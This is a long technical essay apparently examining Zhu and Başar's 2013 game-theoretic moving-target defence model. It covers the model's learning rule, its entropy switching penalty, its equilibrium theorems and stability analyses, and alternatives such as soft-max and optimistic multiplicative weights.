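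Shared vulnerabilities are a common reason moving-target defences fail in practice. Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, describe how most Linux systems of the time randomised the memory addresses of libraries but often left the main program at a fixed address, where attackers could reuse its code. On Windows, some widely used libraries did not move either, and many attacks targeted them. Hobson and colleagues conclude that a technique that covers only part of the relevant attack surface in effect covers none of it. The game supports a less strict rule. When $v_2$ does damage of 1, it is permanently exposed but adds nothing to the defender's loss, because the attacker has better options. It adds to the loss only when its damage exceeds 1.2.

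The floor also affects which vulnerability to repair first. When the damage of $v_2$ is 1.5, repairing $v_1$, the most harmful of the three, leaves the value at 1.5, while repairing $v_2$ lowers it to 1.2. When the damage of $v_2$ is 1, repairing it changes nothing, while repairing either of the others lowers the value from 1.2 to 1. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues looked for the most valuable repairs in their web application by deleting vulnerabilities from the game and re-solving it. Finding the best single repair took just over three minutes, finding the best pair took seven hours, and the search for the best three ran out of time and memory.

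### What the model assumes

The model requires a complete, finite list of vulnerabilities that both players know. This is awkward because Zhu and Başar motivate moving-target defence partly by the failure of firewalls against unreported flaws. Suppose that in the worked example, with the damage of $v_2$ at 1, configuration $c_2$ also has an unknown flaw with damage 3. A defender who plays $c_1$ and $c_2$ with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 then risks $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. A defender who knew about the flaw would use even odds and risk 1.5, while one who stayed in $c_2$ would risk 3. Switching configurations therefore gives some protection against an unlisted flaw, provided that the flaw is not in every configuration. The learning rule that Zhu and Başar add to the model needs less information, because the defender uses the damage observed under each configuration instead of the vulnerability map.

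The list also changes over time. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues point out that researchers discover new attacks every day and repairs disable old ones, so the table of damages needs regular updating. Otherwise, a saddle point computed from it may be a poor guide within months.

In the model, the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues drop this assumption. Their defender loses according to the impact of an attack, while their attacker also cares how easy it is to carry out. The zero-sum strategy still limits the damage, but it can be too cautious. Suppose that $v_3$ is hard to exploit, so the attacker gains only 1 from a successful attack on it, while the defender loses 2. If the defender uses $c_1$ 30% of the time and the attacker knows this, the attacker expects 0.9 from $v_1$, 1 from $v_2$ and 0.7 from $v_3$. The attacker chooses $v_2$, and the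 defender loses 1 instead of the 1.2 it would lose with the zero-sum strategy. Relying on this is risky, because an attacker who simply wanted to do damage would choose $v_3$ and cause an expected loss of 1.4.

Finally, both players move at the same time, although *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) notes that models with a leader and a follower are now common. Letting the attacker learn the defender's probabilities in advance would not change the value of a zero-sum game, as *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) confirms for a related security game. But Hobson and colleagues warn that a defence has to move between the attacker's observation and the attack that follows. If the attacker can identify the current configuration and strike before it changes, the damage is 3 under $c_1$ and 2 under $c_2$. The mixture that was optimal under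 simultaneous moves then gives an average damage of $0.4\times 3+0.6\times 2=2.4$ per round, which is worse than the 2 from always staying in $c_2$.

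## The 2013 learning rule: estimating risk and changing the odds

A defender who knows the whole risk matrix can compute the saddle point once and draw configurations from it indefinitely. Zhu and Başar assume that defenders rarely know the whole matrix, so they add a rule for learning good odds from experience. In each round, the defender draws and deploys a configuration, observes the damage, updates its estimate of that configuration's risk and shifts its probabilities towards the configurations that look safer. The attacker follows the same procedure with attacks.

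### The feedback loop

Zhu and Başar compare the defender's learning process to a feedback loop in which the risk estimate is the sensor, the change of configuration is the actuator, and the rule for adjusting the probabilities is the controller. Unlike a room heated by a thermostat, the attacker adapts to the defender, so two controllers act on the same system and each disturbs the other.

Neither player sees the other's action or knows the payoffs. The defender needs a list of its own configurations, its current probabilities and the damage done in each round, which is far less information than fictitious play needs. Huang and Zhu call this approach *distributed learning* because the players share no information, even though the damage depends on both their actions.

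The rule requires the damage to be visible by the end of the round. If an intruder quietly copies files for months, the defender will record zero damage round after round, and the configuration that let the intruder in will look safe.

Zhu and Başar also present the changing odds as an extra layer of defence. They argue that a resourceful attacker could learn a fixed equilibrium strategy. But at the saddle point, an attacker who knows the odds gains nothing as long as each draw stays secret. The better argument for the loop is that it needs no risk matrix and can respond when the risks change.

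### Estimating the risk

Drop the layer index again, and let $c_t$ be the configuration in use in round $t$ and $r_t$ the damage. The defender's estimate of the risk of configuration $i$ changes as follows:

$$\hat r_{i,t+1}=\begin{cases}\hat r_{i,t}+\mu_t\,(r_t-\hat r_{i,t}) & \text{if } c_t=i,\\ \hat r_{i,t} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only the estimate for the configuration in use changes. Suppose the defender's estimates are 1.5 for $c_1$ and 1 for $c_2$, and an attack on $c_1$ causes damage of 3. With a step size of 1/3, the estimate for $c_1$ rises to 2 and the estimate for $c_2$ stays at 1.

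The attacker keeps a similar estimate $\hat s_j$ of the damage from each attack $j$ and updates it only after using that attack.

These estimates depend on the attacker's habits as well as on the system. A configuration may look safe because it has few vulnerabilities or because the attacker has recently been trying the wrong exploits. If the attacker changes tactics, the estimate for an idle configuration goes out of date, and the defender can't correct it without using that configuration again.

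### Changing the odds

The defender could simply switch to the configuration with the lowest estimated risk, but that would be predictable and would overreact to noise. In the 2013 rule, it chooses new probabilities $x$ that balance the estimated risk against the size of the change from the current probabilities $f$:

$$\min_x\;\sum_i x_i\hat r_i+\epsilon\sum_i x_i\ln\frac{x_i}{f_i}.$$

The first sum is the expected estimated risk. The second is the relative entropy of $x$ from $f$, which is zero when $x=f$ and positive otherwise. The weight $\epsilon>0$ scales the penalty for changing strategy.

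The solution takes a few lines of calculus. Since the probabilities must add up to one, introduce a multiplier $\kappa$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $x_i$ to zero:

$$\hat r_i+\epsilon\left(\ln\frac{x_i}{f_i}+1\right)+\kappa=0 .$$

Solving for $x_i$ gives $f_i e^{-\hat r_i/\epsilon}$ times a constant that is the same for every configuration. Dividing by the sum removes the constant:

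$$f_{i,t+1}=\frac{f_{i,t}\,e^{-\hat r_{i,t}/\epsilon}}{\sum_k f_{k,t}\,e^{-\hat r_{k,t}/\epsilon}} .$$

The objective is strictly convex, so this is the only minimum. Each new probability is proportional to the old one times a factor that shrinks as the estimated risk grows.

Take even odds and the estimates from the example above, 2 for $c_1$ and 1 for $c_2$. Keeping the odds even would give an expected risk of 1.5. The best change depends on $\epsilon$:

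| $\epsilon$ | New probabilities of $c_1$ and $c_2$ | Expected estimated risk | Entropy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 and 0.99995 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 1.069 |
| 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 1.269 | 0.111 | 1.380 |
| 5 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.450 | 0.025 | 1.475 |

As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the total approaches the lowest estimated risk, and as $\epsilon$ grows, it approaches the risk under the current odds. Zhu and Başar call players with a small $\epsilon$ highly rational and players with a large $\epsilon$ irrational.

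That description fits a single step better than a long run, because the changes accumulate. If the estimates stayed at 2 and 1, a defender with $\epsilon=5$ would reach probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 after five rounds, and after 25 rounds it would use $c_1$ less than 1% of the time. Ordinary soft-max choice at the same temperature would give $c_1$ a probability of 45% in every round. So in the 2013 rule, $\epsilon$ affects how quickly the defender abandons a configuration that looks worse, but not whether it does. In 2011, Zhu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in replicator dynamics, where the solution after time $t$ is a soft-max response to the opponent's average play with a temperature of $1/t$.

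The attacker wants high damage, so the sign of the estimate changes. The attacker maximises the expected estimated damage minus its own entropy penalty, and the result is

$$g_{j,t+1}=\frac{g_{j,t}\,e^{\hat s_{j,t}/\epsilon}}{\sum_k g_{k,t}\,e^{\hat s_{k,t}/\epsilon}} .$$

The signs here are consistent with the saddle-point inequality, unlike those Huang and Zhu print for the attacker's problem and the defender's limiting risk estimate.

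The change of sign makes starting values important. If all estimates start at zero, the defender will soon try untried configurations because they look safe, but untried attacks look worthless to the attacker. Suppose an attacker with $\epsilon=1/30$ starts with equal probabilities for three attacks that do damage of 1, 2 and 3 when they succeed. The attacker tries the weakest attack first, and it works. With a step size of 1/2, its estimate rises to 0.5, and the probability of trying each of the others falls below one in a million. Later failures lower the estimate but can't make it negative, so the odds never shift back. The attacker is stuck with the weakest attack unless something slows the update.

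### The smoothed update and its limiting equations

Zhu and Başar do slow it, by moving the odds only part of the way to the new values:

$$f_{i,t+1}=(1-\lambda_t)f_{i,t}+\lambda_t\,\frac{f_{i,t}\,e^{-\hat r_{i,t}/\epsilon}}{\sum_k f_{k,t}\,e^{-\hat r_{k,t}/\epsilon}} .$$

The attacker's version has the same form with a plus sign in the exponents. The step $\lambda_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and a step of 1 gives the original rule. In the example with $\epsilon=1$, a step of 0.1 lowers the probability of $c_1$ from 0.5 to 0.477 instead of 0.27. No action can lose more than a fraction $\lambda_t$ of its probability in one round, so a single lucky attack no longer rules out the other actions.

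If both kinds of step shrink at suitable rates, stochastic approximation connects this noisy process to differential equations. For the odds, they are

$$\dot f_i=f_i\left(\frac{e^{-\hat r_i/\epsilon}}{\sum_k f_k e^{-\hat r_k/\epsilon}}-1\right),\qquad
\dot g_j=g_j\left(\frac{e^{\hat s_j/\epsilon}}{\sum_k g_k e^{\hat s_k/\epsilon}}-1\right).$$

For the estimates, they are

$$\dot{\hat r}_i=f_i\big[(Rg)_i-\hat r_i\big],\qquad
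\dot{\hat s}_j=g_j\big[(f'R)_j-\hat s_j\big].$$

The 2013 paper omits the factors $f_i$ and $g_j$ from the second pair. They belong there because the defender corrects a configuration's estimate only when using that configuration, which happens with probability $f_i$. Without them, the equations fit an earlier rule by Zhu and colleagues that divides each step by the probability of the action. This division makes all the estimates improve at the same average speed, but it also makes the steps for rare actions very large. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* uses the same division and caps the step at 1.

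Both versions of the estimate equations settle at the true risks as long as every action has a positive probability, but they do so at different speeds. Under the 2013 rule, the estimate for a configuration used 1% of the time adjusts a hundred times more slowly than the estimate for one always in use, and at probability zero the estimate never changes.

Writing all four equations on one time scale also assumes that the estimates and the odds change at comparable speeds. In the 2011 soft-max rule, Zhu and colleagues instead made the odds change much more slowly, so that the estimates had time to catch up.

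For large $\epsilon$, the exponential $e^{-\hat r_i/\epsilon}$ is close to $1-\hat r_i/\epsilon$, and the defender's equation becomes approximately

$$\dot f_i=\frac{f_i}{\epsilon}\Big(\sum_k f_k\hat r_k-\hat r_i\Big).$$

This is the replicator equation with estimated risks, slowed by a factor of $\epsilon$. With full steps, the 2013 rule also resembles the machine-learning method *exponential weights*, which multiplies each probability by an exponential of the action's latest payoff. Hadiji and Sachs (2026), in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, note that exponential weights is a round-by-round version of replicator dynamics. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the defender's odds instead move steadily towards the configuration with the lowest estimated risk, much as in continuous-time fictitious play.

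### The case study and the simulations

The abstract of *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* promises a case study and several numerical examples. The case study is the invented four-layer system from the previous section, and the simulations cover only its first layer. The risk matrix, with rows for $c_{1,1}$ and $c_{1,2}$ and columns for the three attacks, is

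$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first simulation, both players learn with $\epsilon=1/30$, and their odds and estimates follow the continuous-time limiting equations. Zhu and Başar report that play converges to a Nash equilibrium of the game, whose value is 2.

This is an easy test. Once the attacker settles on the shared vulnerability, the defender has no reason to adjust its odds further, and any probability of $c_{1,1}$ from one third upwards works. The penalty is also almost negligible at this value of $\epsilon$, so with full steps, a difference of 1 in estimated risk would multiply the odds by about ten trillion in a single round.

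The second simulation replaces the learning attacker with one that randomly draws a new mixed strategy each round from the set of all possible mixtures. Noise between 0 and 0.5 affects the payoffs. The defender follows the smoothed update with several values of $\epsilon$. The defender's odds change more smoothly when $\epsilon$ is larger, as the formula implies.

This run also includes an emergency. From round 99 to round 115, the risk under $c_{1,2}$ jumps, and the defender uses $c_{1,1}$ more often until the alert ends. Zhu and Başar take this as evidence that feedback makes a system more resilient. (They trace the alert to $v_{1,1}$, which must be a slip, because $c_{1,2}$ does not expose that vulnerability.)

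In the simulation, the rule reacts in the right direction, but the reaction has drawbacks. The defender learns of the danger only by using $c_{1,2}$ and suffering the damage. If it uses $c_{1,2}$ in 39% of rounds, a 17-round alert provides fewer than seven observations on average. After moving away, it also has fewer chances to learn that the danger has passed. A quick response needs steps that stay large, but the convergence theorem requires them to shrink over time. With $\mu_t=1/(t+1)$, an observation in round 99 corrects only 1% of the error in the estimate.

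Zhu and Başar give the defender's steady state in this simulation as 0.61 for $c_{1,1}$ and 0.39 for $c_{1,2}$. This can't be a true steady state of the rule, because the update leaves the odds unchanged only if every configuration in use has the same estimated risk. Hadiji and Sachs prove the corresponding condition for a variant of exponential weights. Averaged over all the attacker's random mixtures, each attack has probability 1/3, so the expected risk before noise is 1 under $c_{1,1}$ and 5/3 under $c_{1,2}$. The noise has the same average effect on both, so the defender should keep shifting towards $c_{1,1}$, although a large $\epsilon$ and small steps can make the drift slow enough to look like a steady state.

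At the reported odds, the expected risk before noise is 1.26, whereas a defender who never moved from $c_{1,1}$ would face a risk of 1. Against an attacker who chooses at random and never learns, hiding the configuration has no value, so the best defence is to stay in the safest one.

A final comparison uses the vulnerability measure $\psi$, the relative entropy between the distribution of exposed vulnerabilities and the attacker's odds. Zhu and Başar find that $\psi$ is consistently higher for the learning defender than for a static strategy of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and they interpret a higher value as safer. However, the defender has only two configurations, so the three numbers cannot be the odds of choosing each one. If they refer to the vulnerabilities, no mixture of the two configurations can produce them, because the shared vulnerability always has a weight of one half. Even a fair comparison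 would not show that the learning defender lost less, because $\psi$ does not measure the size of the damage.

### What the entropy penalty measures

Zhu and Başar introduce the entropy term as a switching cost for rearranging defences and replacing one attack surface with another. Huang and Zhu also treat it as a trade-off between usability and security, because frequent configuration changes make a system harder to use. Zhu's 2019 slides label it more exactly as "Cost on changing the strategy (usability)", because the term depends on changes in the probabilities, and a system can change configuration often while its probabilities stay the same.

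At the saddle point in the previous section's worked example, the defender uses $c_1$ with probability 0.4 and $c_2$ with probability 0.6. Once the odds settle there, the entropy penalty is zero in every round. But if the defender draws each configuration independently, it switches from $c_1$ to $c_2$ with probability $0.4\times0.6=0.24$ and from $c_2$ to $c_1$ with the same probability, so the system changes configuration in 48% of rounds. If there is one round an hour and each change interrupts the service for a minute, users lose about 11.5 minutes of service a day, which the defender's objective doesn't include.

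Conversely, when the odds change from even to 0.27 and 0.73, the defender incurs an entropy penalty even if the system was in $c_2$ and the next draw is $c_2$ again.

Pawlick and colleagues report a general form of this objection from Rass and co-authors: payoffs based on mixed strategies do not inherently include the cost of switching between actions over time. The 2013 model adds a term named for this cost, but the objection still applies to it.

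A defender can also follow a given sequence of odds by making each draw depend on the last one, rather than drawing independently, so that the system stays where it is whenever the new odds allow. To go from even odds to 0.27 and 0.73, a defender already in $c_2$ stays there, and a defender in $c_1$ stays with probability 0.54. The overall chance of a move is then 23%. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) explains that draws linked in this way can make the probability of a switch equal to the *total-variation distance* between the old and new odds, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The table compares this minimum switching probability with independent draws and with the penalty at $\epsilon=1$.

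| Odds before and after | Entropy penalty | Chance of a move, linked draws | Chance of a move, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6), no change | 0 | 0% | 48% |
| (0.5, 0.5) to (0.27, 0.73) | 0.11 | 23% | 50% |
| (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01) | 0.64 | 49% | 50% |
| (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5) | 1.61 | 49% | 50% |

A small penalty guarantees that linked draws would rarely move the system, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the total-variation distance by the square root of half the relative entropy. But the penalty is a poor measure of the amount of movement. The last two rows involve the same amount of movement in opposite directions, yet the penalty in the last row is two and a half times that in the row above.

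Linking the draws would not make the claim true either. At constant odds, linked draws never move the system, so a defender at the saddle point would draw once and keep that configuration permanently. An attacker who identified it would do twice as much damage on average. The defence depends on movement that the penalty does not count.

Suppose instead that each change of configuration adds $k$ to the defender's loss, in the same units as the damage. Independent draws at the saddle point then give an average loss of $1.2+0.48k$ per round, while staying in $c_2$ gives a loss of 2. Moving at these odds is worthwhile only if $k$ is below about 1.67. The entropy penalty can't produce this threshold, because it is zero for both policies.

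Some switches also cost more than others. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* gives each pair of configurations its own cost, which for a web application can reflect how many components have to change. The defender incurs this cost whenever the system actually switches. When these costs differ, the least expected cost of moving from one set of odds to another is the *earthmover distance*, as *Metrical task systems on trees via mirror descent and unfair gluing* (2018) explains. Relative entropy does not reflect these differences. Shifting 10% of the probability to a nearly identical configuration costs the same as shifting it to a completely different one, if both had the same probability before.

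*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) still includes a switching cost. The cost arises when a new policy prescribes a different defensive action from the previous policy in the same state, and it grows with the size of the difference. A fixed policy has no switching cost, even if its actions vary as the state changes.

Relative entropy makes more sense as a penalty for changing one's mind. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) uses the same objective, expected utility minus a weighted relative entropy, for a decision-maker who starts with a prior policy and for whom working out a better one takes effort. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats the inverse of the weight as a measure of rationality, which matches Zhu and Başar's account of small and large $\epsilon$. The term is also practical for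 a defender with noisy estimates, because it prevents one bad round from drastically changing the odds.

The interpretation of the attacker's penalty has a similar problem. Zhu and Başar describe the penalty as the time and energy needed to explore and exploit new vulnerabilities. But an attack the attacker has never considered has probability zero, so any strategy that includes it has infinite relative entropy. An attacker who follows the rule can change how often it uses its existing exploits, but it can never add a new one.

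## When the learning settles at an equilibrium

A defender who follows the 2013 rule hopes to reach the saddle-point odds without ever knowing the risk matrix. For this to work, the saddle point must be a steady state, the learning must not get stuck at some other steady state, and play must approach the saddle point. Zhu and Başar prove that saddle points are steady states and that steady states of a certain kind are saddle points. They don't prove that play approaches a saddle point, and when both sides have to randomise, play can spiral away from it.

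### What the 2013 theorems state

According to a theorem in the 2013 paper, the learning algorithms "converge to" the differential equations of the previous section if both kinds of step satisfy the two conditions of stochastic approximation. This means only that play eventually follows solutions of the equations, whether or not those solutions settle at an equilibrium.

The theorem about equilibria assumes that both players have the same constant weight $\epsilon$. It has two parts:

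- Every saddle point of the stage game is a steady state of the equations.
- Every interior steady state is a saddle point, where *interior* means that every configuration and every attack has a positive probability.

Zhu and Başar leave the full proof to a technical report, but a few lines are enough. In the limiting equation, the probability $f_i$ of a configuration grows at the relative rate

$$\frac{e^{-\hat r_i/\epsilon}}{\sum_k f_k e^{-\hat r_k/\epsilon}}-1 .$$

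A saddle point with value $v$ is a steady state when the estimates equal the true risks. No configuration has a risk below $v$ against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, and the average over the defender's mixture is $v$, so every configuration in use has a risk of exactly $v$. The sum in the denominator is then $e^{-v/\epsilon}$, and the growth rate of each configuration in use is zero. Unused configurations stay at probability zero. The same argument applies to the attacker.

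At an interior steady state, the growth rate is zero for every configuration, so all the estimated risks are equal. The estimates have also stopped changing, so they equal the true risks. All configurations are therefore equally risky against the attacker's current odds, and the defender can't gain by changing its own odds. Likewise, all attacks do the same expected damage, so the attacker can't gain either, and the steady state is a saddle point.

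The value of $\epsilon$ plays no part in either argument, so the theorem also holds when the players have different weights.

Later accounts differ on how much the theorem establishes. Huang and Zhu restate only the link between steady states and saddle points. In slides from 2019, Zhu goes further and proposes using the differential equation "to show the convergence of the coupled dynamics to the equilibrium", but the theorem doesn't show convergence.

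### Steady states that are not equilibria

The restriction to interior steady states matters because, as in replicator dynamics, every pair of pure strategies is a steady state, however bad it is for one of the players.

The worked example from the 2013 model has two configurations and three attacks, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, with damages of 3, 1 and 2. None of its six pairs of pure strategies is a saddle point. In one pair, the defender always uses $c_2$ and the attacker always tries $v_1$, which $c_2$ doesn't expose. The attacker gets nothing and could get 2 by switching to $v_3$, but the learning equations leave both strategies unchanged. There is also a line of steady states that aren't equilibria. If the attacker uses only $v_2$, both configurations have a risk of 1, so any mix of the two is steady.

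These points matter less if every action keeps a positive probability and the estimates are correct. In the pair just described, with $\epsilon=1$, a tiny probability of attacking $v_3$ would initially grow at a rate of $e^2-1\approx 6.4$ per unit of time.

The example has no interior steady state. Such a state would require the three attacks to do equal expected damage, but the attacks on $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equal only when the defender uses $c_1$ a third of the time, and those on $v_2$ and $v_3$ only when the defender uses it half the time. The saddle point lies on the boundary, where the attacker never targets $v_2$. The game in Zhu and Başar's simulation also has no interior steady state, because the shared vulnerability always does damage of 2 and the weakest attack can never do more than 1. The second part of their theorem therefore does not apply to the one game on which they test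 it.

### Near the saddle point

Whether play approaches a saddle point depends on what happens to small deviations from it. The calculation that follows does not appear in the 2013 paper. Take a game with two configurations, two attacks and a single saddle point at which both players mix. Let $\varphi$ and $\gamma$ be small deviations of $f_1$ and $g_1$ from their saddle-point values, let $D=\hat r_1-\hat r_2$ be the defender's estimated difference in risk, and let $E=\hat s_1-\hat s_2$ be the attacker's estimated difference in damage. Suppose that all estimates relax towards the true values at rate $k$. To first order, the 2013 equations become

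$$\dot\varphi=-\frac{f_1f_2}{\epsilon}D,\quad \dot D=k(a\gamma-D),\quad \dot\gamma=\frac{g_1g_2}{\epsilon}E,\quad \dot E=k(a\varphi-E),$$

with $a=R_{11}-R_{12}-R_{21}+R_{22}$ and with the probabilities taken at the saddle point. Solutions of such a system are sums of terms $e^{xt}$. Substituting one of them and eliminating the other variables gives

$$x^2(x+k)^2=-k^2K,\qquad K=\frac{a^2f_1f_2g_1g_2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

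Taking square roots on both sides leaves two quadratic equations, $x(x+k)=\pm ik\sqrt K$, with the solutions

$$x=\tfrac12\left(-k\pm\sqrt{k^2\pm 4ik\sqrt K}\right).$$

Adding an imaginary number to $k^2$ makes the real part of the square root larger than $k$. Two of the four values of $x$ therefore have a positive real part for every positive $\epsilon$ and every finite $k$. Small deviations from the saddle point grow as they rotate, so play spirals away from it.

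The delay in the estimates causes this. When the attacker moves towards $v_1$, the defender's estimates take time to reflect the change, and by the time the defender has moved away from $c_1$, the attacker is already turning back. Both sides overshoot because each is reacting to the other's earlier position.

In the worked example, restricted to the attacks on $v_1$ and $v_3$, $a=5$ and each product of probabilities is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, so $K=1.44/\epsilon^2$. The table gives the rate at which a small deviation grows, measured on the timescale of the odds, which advances by $\lambda_t$ in round $t$.

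| $\epsilon$ | $k$ | Growth rate | Time per loop | Growth over one loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 28.6 | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 9.0 | 25 times |
| 1 | 10 | 0.13 | 5.4 | 2.1 times |
| 1/30 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.5 | About 270 times |

A reluctant player (large $\epsilon$) still spirals outwards, but more slowly. Putting back the third attack doesn't stop the spiral, because $v_2$ yields only 1 near the saddle point and its probability dies away. Restoring the factors $f_i$ and $g_j$ that the 2013 paper leaves out of the estimate equations doesn't stop it either. With $\epsilon=1$ and equal steps, the growth rate falls only from 0.36 to 0.32.

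If the estimates are instantaneous, the equation reduces to $x^2=-K$, and to first order play circles the equilibrium. The higher-order terms then determine the outcome, and in a two-by-two game they pull play weakly inwards. The area of any patch of starting points, weighted by $1/(f_1f_2g_1g_2)$, shrinks over time, which rules out closed loops. In the example with $\epsilon=1$, a swing of ten percentage points takes about 100 units of time, or 19 loops, to halve. With steps of $\lambda_t=1/(t+1)$, that is around $10^{43}$ rounds. When the estimates are fast but not instantaneous, the delay pushes play outwards, and this push balances the inward pull at a permanent loop. At $k=100$ the defender's probability of $c_1$ would keep swinging roughly ten points either side of 0.4.

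None of this contradicts the 2013 theorems, which do not address stability, but the calculation does conflict with the stronger claim in the slides. The theorems' conditions on the step sizes do not determine whether the estimates move faster than the odds, although the printed equations update both on the same timescale, which corresponds to $k=1$.

Play settled in Zhu and Başar's simulation only because the attacker could rely on the shared vulnerability. If that vulnerability had caused damage below 0.75 instead of 2, the attacker would have needed to mix the other two attacks. With the same $\epsilon=1/30$ and $k=1$, deviations from the resulting mixed saddle point would have grown at a rate of about 2.9.

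### Cycles, and what the average is worth

Circling is a general feature of this kind of learning. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a large family of continuous-time rules in which each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned and chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total minus a penalty. With an entropy penalty, the rule is replicator dynamics.

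They proved that if a zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players have different penalties. The proof uses two facts. First, the flow preserves volume in the space of payoff differences, so a ball of starting points cannot collapse onto an equilibrium. Second, a function of the running totals stays constant, like the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ in the two-server game, and this keeps play from escaping to infinity.

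For games without an interior equilibrium, Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that players first stop using the actions that are not part of any equilibrium, then keep moving among the rest. In the worked example, an attacker of this type would drop $v_2$ and keep cycling between $v_1$ and $v_3$.

Moving in separate rounds makes matters worse. *Multiplicative weights*, another name for the exponential weights of the previous section, multiplies each $f_i$ by $e^{-\eta (Rg)_i}$ and rescales, with a step size $\eta$. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that it moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, where some actions have probability zero. The core of the argument is short. Measure the distance to the saddle point by the relative entropy of $f^*$ from $f$ plus that of $g^*$ from $g$. In one round, the defender's part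 changes by

$$\eta f^{*\prime}Rg+\ln\sum_i f_i e^{-\eta (Rg)_i}\;\ge\;\eta\,(f^{*\prime}Rg-f'Rg),$$

because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The attacker's part changes by at least $\eta\,(f'Rg-f'Rg^*)$. The two bounds add up to $\eta\,(f^{*\prime}Rg-f'Rg^*)$, which is zero, since at an interior saddle point each side's equilibrium strategy yields the value of the game against anything. The distance can therefore never shrink.

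In the two-server game with $\eta=0.2$, a small deviation from equilibrium doubles about every 139 rounds. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it, and Bailey and Piliouras's result covers steps that decrease over time. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung proves that multiplicative weights goes to the boundary with any constant step, and notes that some researchers had instead expected it to behave like replicator dynamics.

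For the continuous-time family, Mertikopoulos and colleagues bound a player's *regret*, the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed action in hindsight. After time $t$ the regret is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the opponent does. For a defender with two configurations and an entropy penalty of weight one, the constant is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. By time 100, the defender's average damage is therefore at most 0.007 above the value of the game, even if the attacker always knows the probability of each configuration.

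This makes cycling nearly harmless for a defender facing one persistent attacker whose every success is visible, because an attacker who exploits the current odds pushes the defender off them. Cycling is more dangerous when other intruders strike too rarely to affect the learning. Suppose the defender of the two servers is cycling against one attacker, with its chance of using A swinging between 70% and 30%. A second intruder who knows the phase of the cycle and searches the likelier server does expected damage of about 0.63 per strike, averaged over the cycle, even though the defender's average odds are exactly even. An intruder who needs to get in only once will wait for the top of the swing, when the expected damage is 0.7.

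A defender can avoid this by drawing its configurations from the average of its past odds. But the guarantee on averages doesn't automatically extend to the 2013 rule, because that rule calculates its exponents from smoothed estimates rather than the payoffs themselves, and then moves the odds only part of the way to the result.

### A fixed reference point

The entropy penalty in the 2013 rule slows the players down but never pulls them back. Measuring change from a fixed reference, such as equal odds, instead of from the current odds gives ordinary soft-max choice. If the estimates are fast and the players move gradually towards their soft-max responses, the equations near the steady state become

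$$\dot\varphi=-\varphi-\frac{f_1f_2}{\epsilon}a\gamma,\qquad \dot\gamma=-\gamma+\frac{g_1g_2}{\epsilon}a\varphi ,$$

and the exponents are $x=-1\pm i\sqrt K$, with $K$ now calculated at the soft-max steady state. Deviations still rotate, but they shrink by a factor of $e$ in every unit of time.

The speed of the estimates is essential here. If they relax at rate $k$, the same calculation gives the condition for stability as

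$$K<\frac{(1+k)^2}{k}.$$

If the estimates and the odds update at the same rate ($k=1$), $K$ must be below 4 for the learning to settle, which in the worked example means a temperature above about 0.6. At a temperature of 0.1, the estimates would have to update about 140 times as fast as the odds. The 2013 equations dropped both the fixed reference and the slower odds of the 2011 soft-max rule.

The price, as in the two-server game, is a steady state slightly off the saddle point. With the attacks on $v_1$ and $v_3$ only, the worked example gives:

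| Temperature | Defender's probability of $c_1$ | Attacker's probability of $v_1$ | Worst-case risk at the defender's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle point | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.393 | 0.409 | 1.215 |
| 1 | 0.391 | 0.489 | 1.218 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.518 | 1.412 |

This looks like a good trade-off for the defender. At a temperature of 1, an attacker who learned the steady-state odds would gain only 1.5% over the value of the game and would have no cycle to exploit. This game somewhat favours soft-max, however, because its saddle point is already close to even odds. If the best strategy used one configuration 95% of the time, a high temperature would hurt the defender far more.

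### Optimistic updates

Another remedy keeps the exact saddle point as its target. An *optimistic* rule counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, in effect betting that the latest change will repeat itself. For the defender, multiplicative weights becomes

$$f_{i,t+1}\propto f_{i,t}\,\exp\!\big(-\eta\,[\,2(Rg_t)_i-(Rg_{t-1})_i\,]\big).$$

Each player extrapolates the other's strategy and responds to where it is heading, which counteracts the overshoot. In the two-server game with $\eta=0.2$, a small deviation now halves about every 137 rounds, which is about as fast as it doubles under the plain rule.

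Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that under this rule the current strategies converge, not just their averages. This is called *last-iterate convergence*. The game must have a unique saddle point, both players must start by giving every action equal probability, and the step size must be constant and small enough. In the proof, the relative entropy from the saddle point falls by at least an amount of order $\eta^3$ each round until play is close to that point, and each later round brings play closer. The theorem doesn't specify how small the step size must be, and the two phases may need different step sizes.

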